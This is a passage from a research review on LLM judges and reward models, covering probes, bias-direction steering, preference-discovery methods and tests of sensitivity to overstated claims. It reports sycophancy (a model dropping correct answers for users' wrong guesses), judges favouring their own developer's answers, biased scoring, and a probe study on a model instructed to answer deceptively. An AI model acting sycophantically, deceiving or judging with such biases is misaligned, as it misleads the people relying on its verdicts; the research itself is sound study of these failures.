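| Picks the right answer | 45% | 45% |
| After removing information about polish | 73% | 50% |
| After removing information about the instruction | 23% | 45% |

Both judges choose the right answer 45% of the time, about as often as the real judges did on LLMBar. Both could also represent which answer follows the instruction, since a model may need that information to understand the text. A probe trained on human labels would then do equally well on both. The judges differ only in the last two rows, which require changing the activations.

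Finding the probe's direction without human labels reduces their influence. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, ended each prompt once with the statement that choice 1 was better and once with the statement that choice 2 was. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the direction along which the differences varied most. Someone still has to decide which end of that direction means "better".

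Across six datasets and four model families, this label-free probe agreed with human labels more often than prompting did for every model except the smallest. This is better evidence of a readout failure than a probe trained on labels can give, because the probe's direction comes from how the model itself distinguishes the two statements. Training on human labels improved the probe further, more for judging text quality than for common-sense reasoning. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because judging text is more subjective. If so, the labels taught the probe some of the raters' tastes. On LLMBar with Llama 3.1 70B, all three methods did worse on the adversarial items, but both kinds of probe declined less than prompting did.

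Mukherjee and Sitaram's results without trained probes are less encouraging. They applied the judge's own output step to earlier layers to see what verdict it would have given at each one. On the adversarial items, the verdict was wrong at every layer, so there is no sign that the judge reaches the right verdict midway and then loses it. However, this method can miss information that the output step cannot decode, and the flipped verdicts suggest that the middle layers hold some information of this kind.

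*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a failure near the output. The paper traces which connections in a network produce a judgment when the model rates a text and when it classifies one. The two tasks shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, which fed a separate branch for each format. The evaluation in the shared components stayed stable, but the branches produced inconsistent answers. This explains why a judge might contradict itself when the answer format changes, though a stable evaluation can still differ from a person's.

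### Directions that carry a bias

The biases are easier to locate than the concept of quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) attached irrelevant cues to answers and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. One cue, a note that most previous reviewers had disliked the answer, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. Favourable cues had much less effect overall.

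For three open models, they took cases where an unfavourable cue had cost an answer at least 2 points and compared the activations with and without it. This gives a direction v for each cue, which they can add to the activations h of a new input:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding a cue's direction to the judge's activations (positive α) should make the judge behave as if the cue were present, and subtracting it (negative α) should cancel the effect of a cue that is present. Adding the reviewer direction on clean inputs moved Llama's scores by 3.43 points, compared with 0.31 for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting it on inputs that contained the cue removed about 61% of the distortion. How far an input's activations lay along such directions also helped predict which scores would drop. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, this measure correctly ranked a degraded judgment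 against a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

Because Xu and colleagues chose cases in which the score had fallen, their directions may partly represent "give a lower score". They tested this by replacing the direction for one cue with the direction for another. The substitutes had about 40% to 45% of the original effect, so part of each direction is shared and part is specific to the cue. The team says the directions are sufficient to control the scores but does not claim that judges normally use them when scoring.

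Three people compared the answers with and without such cues and rated their quality as equal, which supports calling the effect a bias. But the people had an advantage over the judge, because they saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, while the judge was given one version at a time.

### Removing a bias without improving the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for length in each judge's activations and removed it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias in the opposite direction, but agreement with human labels did not change. If the length bias had been hiding a sound judgment, removing it should have increased agreement.

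This is the paper's most important result for the question of concepts, and it counts against the simplest version of readout failure. On a benchmark like LLMBar, where the longer answer is usually wrong, removing a judge's preference for length should make it more accurate if it has a separate, sound assessment of the answers, and only less biased if it doesn't. It is also possible that polish and tone continued to favour the wrong answers, or that removing the direction damaged useful information as well. Where length is unrelated to the label, removing a preference for it would have little effect on accuracy in any case.

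Fein and colleagues did the same to their five reward models, with more varied results. Their direction p is the average activation for long correct solutions minus the average for short ones, scaled to a length of 1. They then subtract from each activation the part that lies along p:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The table shows how often each model preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one, before and after this step.

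| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B behaves like the readout-failure judge in the invented example. It could recognise correct solutions, but a length penalty overrode this ability, and removing the penalty restored most of its accuracy. The same intervention supports a different diagnosis for DeBERTa, whose accuracy falls to about chance because its apparent skill came only from its preference for long answers.

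Removing the length direction has almost no benefit on ordinary answers. Average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose the best of 64 attempts at each maths problem, and DeBERTa accounts for all of the increase. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. As Fein and colleagues argue, these results show that the correction does little harm. They also suggest that a bias can be real and removable without causing many of a model's everyday mistakes.

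The paper divides biases by whether this kind of correction works. It classes length, expressed uncertainty and position as removable, and sycophancy and a preference for particular models' styles as resistant. The check was to train a classifier to detect each bias in the activations, remove the direction it found, and train a second classifier. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only to 0.770, so that model represents length in more than one direction.

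Sycophancy was hard to remove because the activations did not cleanly separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, removing an agreement direction reduced how often AllenAI-Llama-8B gave up a right answer for a user's wrong guess, from 50.0% to 36.2%. It also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct guess after getting the question wrong, from 82.6% to 37.2%, so a judge edited this way would be less able to use a user's opinion as evidence.

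The evidence for putting style in the resistant group is weaker. Classifiers could partly detect style in all five models, with scores from 0.66 to 0.85, but removing one direction lowered the scores for four of them to about 0.53, much as it did for position. The scores before removal also show that activations contain information about writing style, which a probe would need to rely on the difference between weak and strong writers in LLMBar.

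Whether a bias can be removed does not show whether it is a readout failure or part of the judge's concept of quality. A person might sincerely think longer essays are better and hold this as a separate opinion that is easy to delete, so a removable bias can still be part of the concept. A bias might also resist removal in a judge that values only correctness, because the judge cannot separate good reasons for agreeing with a user from bad ones. Developers can still use the division between removable and resistant biases to identify which ones they can correct without retraining.

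### What a better test would look like

A better test would train the probe on something more specific than human preference, which for LLMBar could be whether an answer follows the instruction. The same model should write both answers in every training pair, with similar length and polish, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting which model wrote an answer. The probe should then work on new benchmarks without retraining.

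The next step is to remove that information and see whether the verdict changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide a template for this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, though their probe was for truth instead of quality. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of simpler features, to list the features that the probe relied on and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists.

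Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Most of what the probe read therefore mattered little to the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. Nearly all the changed answers went from "true" to "false", so the features influenced the answer without making it more honest.

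The main evidence would be whether verdicts get better or worse when the information found by the probe is changed. If the judge uses information about whether a response follows the instruction, removing it should make verdicts worse, and strengthening it should improve verdicts on the items the judge gets wrong. The removal should leave unrelated abilities intact, since general damage to the model would also make verdicts worse. If neither change affects the verdict, the probe has found something that the judge represents but does not use to assess quality.

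Researchers could also train a probe on the judge's own verdicts, using easier pairs in which length and polish do not favour either answer. With no human labels to suggest a standard, the probe would look for what the judge itself treats as better. Researchers could then apply it to the adversarial items. If the probe picked the right answers where the judge's verdicts were wrong, that would be good evidence that the judge's own standard was sound but was not reflected in its output. If the probe made the same mistakes as the verdicts, the 84.6% would be better evidence of what the people who labelled LLMBar value than of what the judges value.

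## Differences from human preferences that no one had listed in advance

Most of the tests described so far began when a researcher suspected a particular bias, such as judges favouring long answers or their own writing, and built a test for it. This works well for surface cues, which are easy to suspect because few people would defend them, but less well when judges and people have different standards of quality. If a judge favoured firm plans and people preferred to keep their options open, neither preference would look like a mistake, so nobody would think to test for the difference.

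Automatic searches can find possible biases that no one had listed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose features that might sway decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, then tested each feature by varying it in the input. The biases it found in seven models included responses to Spanish fluency and to the formality of the writing. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar search to language-model judges. But a feature that changes a model's verdict may also change people's verdicts, so showing that models and people have different standards requires human choices on the same answers.

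Ordinary answers also differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them does not show which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats the two explanations as equally plausible.

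### How to find a feature without naming it first

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) derived the features from the answers themselves. They took 27,734 pairs of answers from three collections of human choices: Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, in which people discussed values and contentious topics with chatbots. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, then had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs.

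An embedding model turns each answer in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other shows how the two answers differ. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. Because it has so few features to use, each one tends to represent a single recognisable contrast, such as refusing a request versus fulfilling it.

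The features have no names at this point, so GPT-5.1 looks at the five pairs where each feature is strongest and proposes a description. GPT-5-mini then reads the description and, for each of 100 other pairs, picks the answer that fits it better. The team kept a description only if these picks matched the feature's values better than expected by chance, and 18 of the 32 passed.

The last step measures how much each feature affects choices when length stays constant. For people, and separately for each judge, the team fits

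$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

where D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, and x is the difference in length. The Δ win-rate is the average change in A's predicted chance of winning when D goes from 0 to 1. If the answers are equally long, α is −0.2 and β is 0.4, A's chance rises from 45% to 55%, so the Δ win-rate is +10 points.

This formula controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which developed the method for human choices, gives an example from Community Alignment. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The questions had little to do with sustainability,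 and people were apparently rejecting the digression.

Another problem is that GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions and was also one of the judges. If people care about a quality that GPT-5.1 has no concept of, that quality may be among the 14 features that never got a usable description. The method can also detect only differences that the answers contain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data, found that answers from different models are often too alike to reveal some of the main differences in people's values.

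More than half of what is predictable about these judges' choices has no description yet. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features predict the choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66. A network trained directly on the choices scores 0.81 to 0.84, but it yields at most six features that anyone can describe.

### Concrete plans, feelings and refusals

The clearest difference was that all three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favoured those that focus on flexibility and uncertainty.

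The overall agreement rates help to show why this result matters.

| Judge | Agrees with people | Agrees with the other judges | Picks the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

A judge agrees with a person 70% of the time on these questions, which are matters of opinion, compared with the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found between two people on MT-Bench. The rates in the table are still compatible with judges that share the majority's standard completely. Suppose that each pair contains an answer most people would prefer, that a judge picks it 90% of the time, and that an individual picks it 75% of the time. If their departures from the majority are independent, two judges will agree 82% of the time and a judge will agree with a person 70% of the time, almost exactly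 as in the table.

They don't rule out a different standard either, and the result on concreteness suggests one. Random variation in people's votes pulls a feature's effect towards zero but does not reverse it, so concreteness is a better candidate for a concept mismatch than most of the surface cues. It is uncertain exactly what people and judges disagree about. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment annotators preferred actionable steps to abstract advice about mindset by 17 points, so people evidently don't dislike concreteness as such. They may be reacting to rigidity, or to something else the description only partly captures.

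The evidence that judges and people differ over answers about feelings is weaker. Both preferred answers about emotions, empathy or spirituality to answers about personal growth and resilience. The judges' preference was stronger by at least seven points, but random variation in the human votes could explain the gap.

The judges differed on refusals. Claude was about four points less favourable than people to answers that fulfil a sensitive request, while the other two were close to people. Claude and GPT-5.1 were both about six points less favourable than people to answers that fulfil an inappropriate or harmful request. Developers may well want this difference, because a judge that copied Chatbot Arena voters would be worse at judging safety. Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered an answer's win rate on Arena by 31 points, often in favour of an answer with harmful content. Reversing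 the 1,000 votes where this was most pronounced raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%.

GPT-5.1 also picked answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. This comparison lacks the controls used in proper tests of self-preference, so the cause could be anything those answers have in common. Wedgwood and colleagues offer a partial explanation: the feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 picked the OpenAI answer and people did not. This would make sense if the OpenAI answer was the refusal, but the paper describes it as the one that fulfilled the request, which GPT-5.1 should have liked less than people did. A quarter is also not a large excess, since an average feature is active in about one pair in eight.

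### Whether Reddit votes measure quality

Agreement was far lower on 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice. GPT-5.1, the only judge in this part of the study, agreed with Reddit users' votes about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

Careless voting cannot produce a figure below chance, such as this 30%. Either GPT-5.1 and Reddit users wanted opposite things, or something went wrong with the data. Reversed vote labels, for example, would turn an ordinary 70% into 30%. Wedgwood and colleagues do not discuss why the figure is so low. Movva and colleagues, using Reddit votes from the same project, provide some evidence for a real difference. They also found that users prefer informal comments, and that users prefer anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance. Still, I would not put much weight on the 30% until someone has rechecked the labels.

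If the labels are right, Reddit users preferred short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable than users to comments that explained facts and formal procedures instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance equipment.

The votes are a doubtful standard for legal advice. In Stanford's dataset (2023), one comment counts as better than another if it has a higher score and was posted no earlier, which removes the advantage of arriving first. A model trained on the resulting labels predicts about 73% of new ones, so they are not just noise. But scores are public, and a high score attracts more votes. Voters also need no legal training or legal problem of their own, so the comment they prefer is not necessarily the more accurate one. Someone scrolling past may upvote "sue them" because it is satisfying to read.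 GPT-5.1's caution might be closer to what a lawyer would recommend, but no lawyers rated these comments.

### Agreement among judges of legal reasoning

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 read the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and assessed whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared these assessments with the Court's own reasoning in 22 cases and scored from 1 to 5 how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had handled each of four steps. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the assessments in the same way.

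Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But the correlation between each judge's scores and the students' average was only 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own and cannot replace human evaluators.

The conclusion is reasonable, but these figures exaggerate the gap. Most of the students' scores were 4 or 5, and 87% of comparisons between students were within a point, so there was little variation for them to agree about. Their average is also an unreliable target. With three raters and agreement of 0.09, its reliability is roughly

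$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

A judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores had in common would still correlate with their average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation was about two thirds of that, and Claude's about a third. The pattern also does not hold for conciseness, where the judges agreed with one another no more than the students did. Both groups produced the same ranking of the three prompts that the team had given GPT-5.4.

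The judges and the students also found fault with different steps of the assessments, which is harder to attribute to noise. With two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step on whether the restriction had a legitimate aim, while the students saw more serious problems in the last step, on whether the restriction was proportionate. In a case about photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the Court accepted the restriction partly because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point, and its assessments scored 2 out of 5 on proportionality.

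Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and adding more judges may not help. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges did about as well as the best single judge, with 47.9% correct against 48.1% in one comparison and 50.4% against 50.3% in another. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, voting should have removed many of them. A small model trained on human preferences did better than the vote.

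### A lean that starts in pretraining

The judges in these studies had been through several stages of training, any of which could have produced the differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced one difference to the first stage, pretraining.

Researchers had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and about communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question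 asked for the worst thing.

Llama-based models lean toward agency only in comparison with Gemma, and they still favor words about communion overall. The ten highest-scoring words for a Llama-based model included on average 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency, compared with 5 and none for Gemma.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to these words, both after pretraining alone and after later training to follow instructions. To compare two models across their whole shared vocabulary, the team used the score

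$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second model give a word. The second bracket is, up to a constant and a scaling factor, the reward that would turn the first model into the second, by the same mathematics that links training scores to changes in probability. The first bracket keeps out words that neither model would use. Going from a small Gemma to a small Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" the lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap mostly grew with size.

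Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 human preferences. The gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. In further runs, training on about 100,000 preferences removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, though that team chose a training method that preserved more of the original model. Developers therefore can't assume that training on human preferences has removed the lean.

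Llama and Gemma have both learned what love and freedom are, but they rank them differently. This fits Wentworth's narrower claim that pretraining supplies human concepts of the things people care about, which doesn't extend to how people value those things. It counts against the stronger claim that pretraining leaves little to correct, because the same human choices produced different reward models depending on where training began. Ordinary preference data presumably contains little about freedom and love, and a reward model keeps its original leaning on topics the data doesn't cover.

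Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some support for the optimists. They argue that models learn in pretraining which reasons for a choice are plausible, and can state them when asked, but that ordinary preference training doesn't use this knowledge. When they had a language model name the relevant considerations and steered learning towards those, they predicted people's choices about moral dilemmas and films better.

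Judging one-word answers to a question with no right answer is also very different from comparing two essays. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which multi-word answers showed similar patterns, but they did not test whether the bias changes verdicts on ordinary answers.

### Whether there is one human concept to match

People disagree about whether freedom matters more than love, so a judge that departs from the average person's preferences might still share some people's concept of quality.

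People differ a great deal in what they mean by even simple words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected people's ratings of how similar various things are and which features they have. They estimate that at least ten to thirty distinct variants of the meanings of common nouns exist in the population. People are unlikely to agree more closely on what "good answer" means.

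Human preference datasets also contradict one another. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters like an informal tone, but PRISM annotators strongly dislike it. HH-RLHF annotators favoured refusing violent or illegal requests, unlike Arena voters, so the finding that some judges favour refusals more than people do may depend on whose votes were pooled. Annotators within a single dataset differ as well. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

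The choice of human raters can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that people and small open models gave to 1,600 news summaries. The scores from the larger of these models correlated at 0.41 with those of a panel of three experts and five crowd workers, and at 0.69 with those of the experts alone. Some of the apparent disagreement between judges and people was evidently disagreement between experts and crowd workers.

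Yet even with the experts, there was almost no relationship (0.09) between the cases that were hard for people and those that were hard for models. Hard cases were those where individual scores strayed furthest from what a statistical model of the raters predicted. Across the full panels, models' scores were less steady on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and people's on whether it was coherent. This could mean that people and models have different concepts of quality, since we might expect raters with the same concept to be unsteady on the same borderline cases. But it may also be that the models Cong and colleagues used, which had at most 14 billion parameters, are bad at checking facts against a source.

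The reply is right that a difference from the average is not enough to show that a judge has a nonhuman concept. But to show that it has a human one, somebody would have to find people who judge as it does. Movva and colleagues estimated how much weight individual annotators give to particular features. Researchers could do the same for a judge and check whether any group of people has similar weights on all the features together. A judge could fall within the human range on concreteness, refusals and formality, and still have a combination of weights that no person has. Wedgwood and colleagues compared their judges only with pooled votes, so their results can't settle this.

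Models from three companies all favoured concreteness, although people on the whole did not. If each model had learned one human standard among many, we would expect the models to disagree more often. Something common to their training is a more likely explanation, even if some people share the preference.

A developer who replaces a crowd of raters with a single judge, human or model, replaces many standards with one. Marti and colleagues found that people strongly tend to wrongly believe that others mean the same thing by a word as they do. A developer who writes "helpful" in a judging prompt can easily make that mistake about both the judge and the users.

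## Judges that miss a change in what a claim asserts

A judge that ignores length, order, formatting and flattery could still give a careful claim and an exaggerated one the same score. Most bias tests change something that should not affect the verdict and check whether the verdict stays the same. This failure can be tested by changing what a text asserts and checking whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

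### Invariance and sensitivity

Let J(x) be a judge's verdict on a text x, and let Tx be the same text after an edit T. Chen and colleagues divide edits by whether they change the correct verdict, and define two measures:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0. It would pass every test of bias even though its verdict doesn't depend on the text. A judge that changes its verdict whenever a single word changes has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges average 0.5, so a single averaged score would hide the difference between them.

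Whether an edit should change a judge's verdict depends on how it alters the meaning and on what the judge is assessing, not on the size of the edit. Changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while a complete rewrite may leave the claim as it was. Making a sentence more formal should not affect a judgment of its accuracy, but it can affect a judgment of its tone.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used both edits meant to lower a score and edits meant to leave it unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the novelty of their later study when they believe that nobody had measured sensitivity in judges before. Their study adds human decisions about which edits matter, and compares judges' sensitivity at similar levels of invariance.

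### Wider claims and stronger claims

The study is about scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Some edits widen a claim's scope to cover more people or situations, while others strengthen its commitment by stating the same thing with more certainty or force. The table shows each type of edit applied to an invented sentence: "Taken with food, the drug may have eased sleep problems in some older men." The last column shows how often the judges changed their verdict after edits of that type.

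| Edit | Example | Group | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some older men" → "most older men" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend to a related subject | "sleep problems" → "sleep and mood problems" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Turn an observation into a general fact | "may have eased" → "may ease" | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | "older men" → "older adults" | Scope | 29.9% |
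| Remove a condition | delete "taken with food" | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | "eased" → "greatly eased" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | "may have eased" → "eased" | Strength | 21.0% |

One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then compared each pair of sentences with the evidence and said which, if either, claimed too much. They did not know which sentence had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate the claim. Seven judge models from seven developers graded the sentences. The study covers four domains but does not report results for each one.

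To turn grades into verdicts, the team chose a cutoff for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. At those cutoffs, the judges changed their verdict after an average of 5.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) and only 32% of edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319). The high S largely reflects the choice of cutoffs, so the low R is the more informative result. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to edits that should have changed the verdict, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 9%. Most of the seven judges are cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better.

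The S figure also leaves out length, the most studied surface cue. The team had planned two kinds of harmless edit that lengthened sentences, but the annotators could not agree on whether the longer sentences still made the same claim. The figure therefore covers only changes to formatting, formality and word order.

Judges noticed 38.3% of edits that widened a claim's scope and 26.2% of edits that strengthened its commitment, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges showed a gap in this direction, though for one it was only 0.3 points. The two groups of edits changed sentence length by similar amounts, so the size of the edits does not explain the gap. A judge that misses stronger commitment will not mark it down, which may partly explain why confident wording sways some judges.

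The grouping is debatable because removing "taken with food" arguably widens the claim to people who take the drug without food. Moving that type of edit to the scope group would increase the gap to about 0.16. The clearest result may therefore be that judges often miss changes in small words such as "may" and "greatly". The paper's abstract also states that asking a model for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the team did not test this.

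### How well surface form predicts human labels

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels that researchers use to check judges. They trained simple programs to predict which answer in a pair the label favours, without using the meaning of either answer. One program used only the word count. Another used ten measures, such as the amount of punctuation and the rate of hedging words, and a third used short strings of letters.

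These programs picked the favoured answer in 67.4% of MT-Bench's pairs, where the labels are human votes. They scored 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% on RM-Bench, which presents its answers in three styles. Guessing would score 50%. The paper gives a range of 55–67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no comparable figure.

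Two human raters agree on about 81% of MT-Bench votes, and a judge using surface form alone gets more than half of the way from guessing to that rate. Surface cues are hard to remove. RewardBench's designers tried to stop judges from gaining by choosing longer answers, and as a result, always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time. Estimates also vary between studies. Mukherjee and Sitaram report 96% for length alone on RewardBench 2, so the estimates may depend heavily on how researchers select the pairs.

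A vote can be predictable without being superficial. The MT-Bench answers came from six models of very different ability, and a program can use strings of letters to identify which model wrote an answer. If it learned to recognise GPT-4's style, it would predict many votes correctly because GPT-4's answers were usually better.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. It analyses 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored several models' answers to the same prompt. The identity of the model and the position of its answer explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. Of the twelve, length had the strongest association with scores, and an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.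 A survey of the same people's priorities had not asked about length. But these people also tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative, so length may have affected their scores through qualities they did care about.

What counts as surface form can also be unclear. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that surface features explained clinicians' choices between answers slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But its surface features include the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, which most people would count as part of quality.

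Still, the MT-Bench result makes agreement with human votes weaker evidence that a judge shares the human concept of quality. Suppose 70 of 100 votes go to the better answer, the other 30 go to whichever answer looks better, and the better-looking answer is the better one half the time. A judge that considers only appearance will agree with about 65 votes, and one that always identifies the better answer will agree with about 85. A judge would have to make the same mistakes as the voters to agree with all 100.

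Claims that a judge fails to match the human concept have the same weakness. In this example, teaching the last judge to ignore appearance would lower its agreement from 100 to 85, which might make it seem further from human standards. Tests based on known edits are more informative, because researchers know what changed and can ask people directly whether the change matters.

### Checking whether a document is still current

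*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on whether a cited document had been replaced by a given date. The documents were internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which document replaced which, so the question had a definite answer. The judge saw an answer citing one document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of that document and a newer one. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the judge had to infer it.

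In some runs the judge also saw a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. The team had deleted half the entries in this record. The table covers the 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing. A judge got credit only if it said that the cited document had been replaced.

| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
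|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges had the same two documents every time. In most cases they could tell that one had replaced the other, but they often failed to report the replacement when the record didn't mention it. This happened even when the record included a true statement that it listed no replacement. Gemini missed two cases in which the newer document's title described the older one as now historic.

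Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable, and the judges made almost no mistakes when the record was complete. The warning also brought back errors on correct answers. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these answers outdated when it had only the documents, none when it also had the incomplete record, and 8 again when the warning was added. Gemini's errors went from 6 to none and back to 6. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

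Shah and colleagues later gave judges the option to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, and the other judges used it for at most 3. Gemini may therefore have detected some conflicts earlier without reporting them, although the option itself could have prompted it to look for conflicts.

A judge that catches errors may also reject correct claims. In a pilot run, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations. But it also objected to 43 of the same 48 when the question gave a date before the replacement existed, which made the citations correct. It almost always objected, regardless of the date. Each of the four judges in the table wrongly objected to at most 3 of the 48 correct citations when it had only the documents.

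### Different standards, weak attention or a coarse scale

If a judge gives a careful claim and an overstated one the same score, it may have failed to detect the difference, detected it but given it no weight, or used a scale too coarse to show it.

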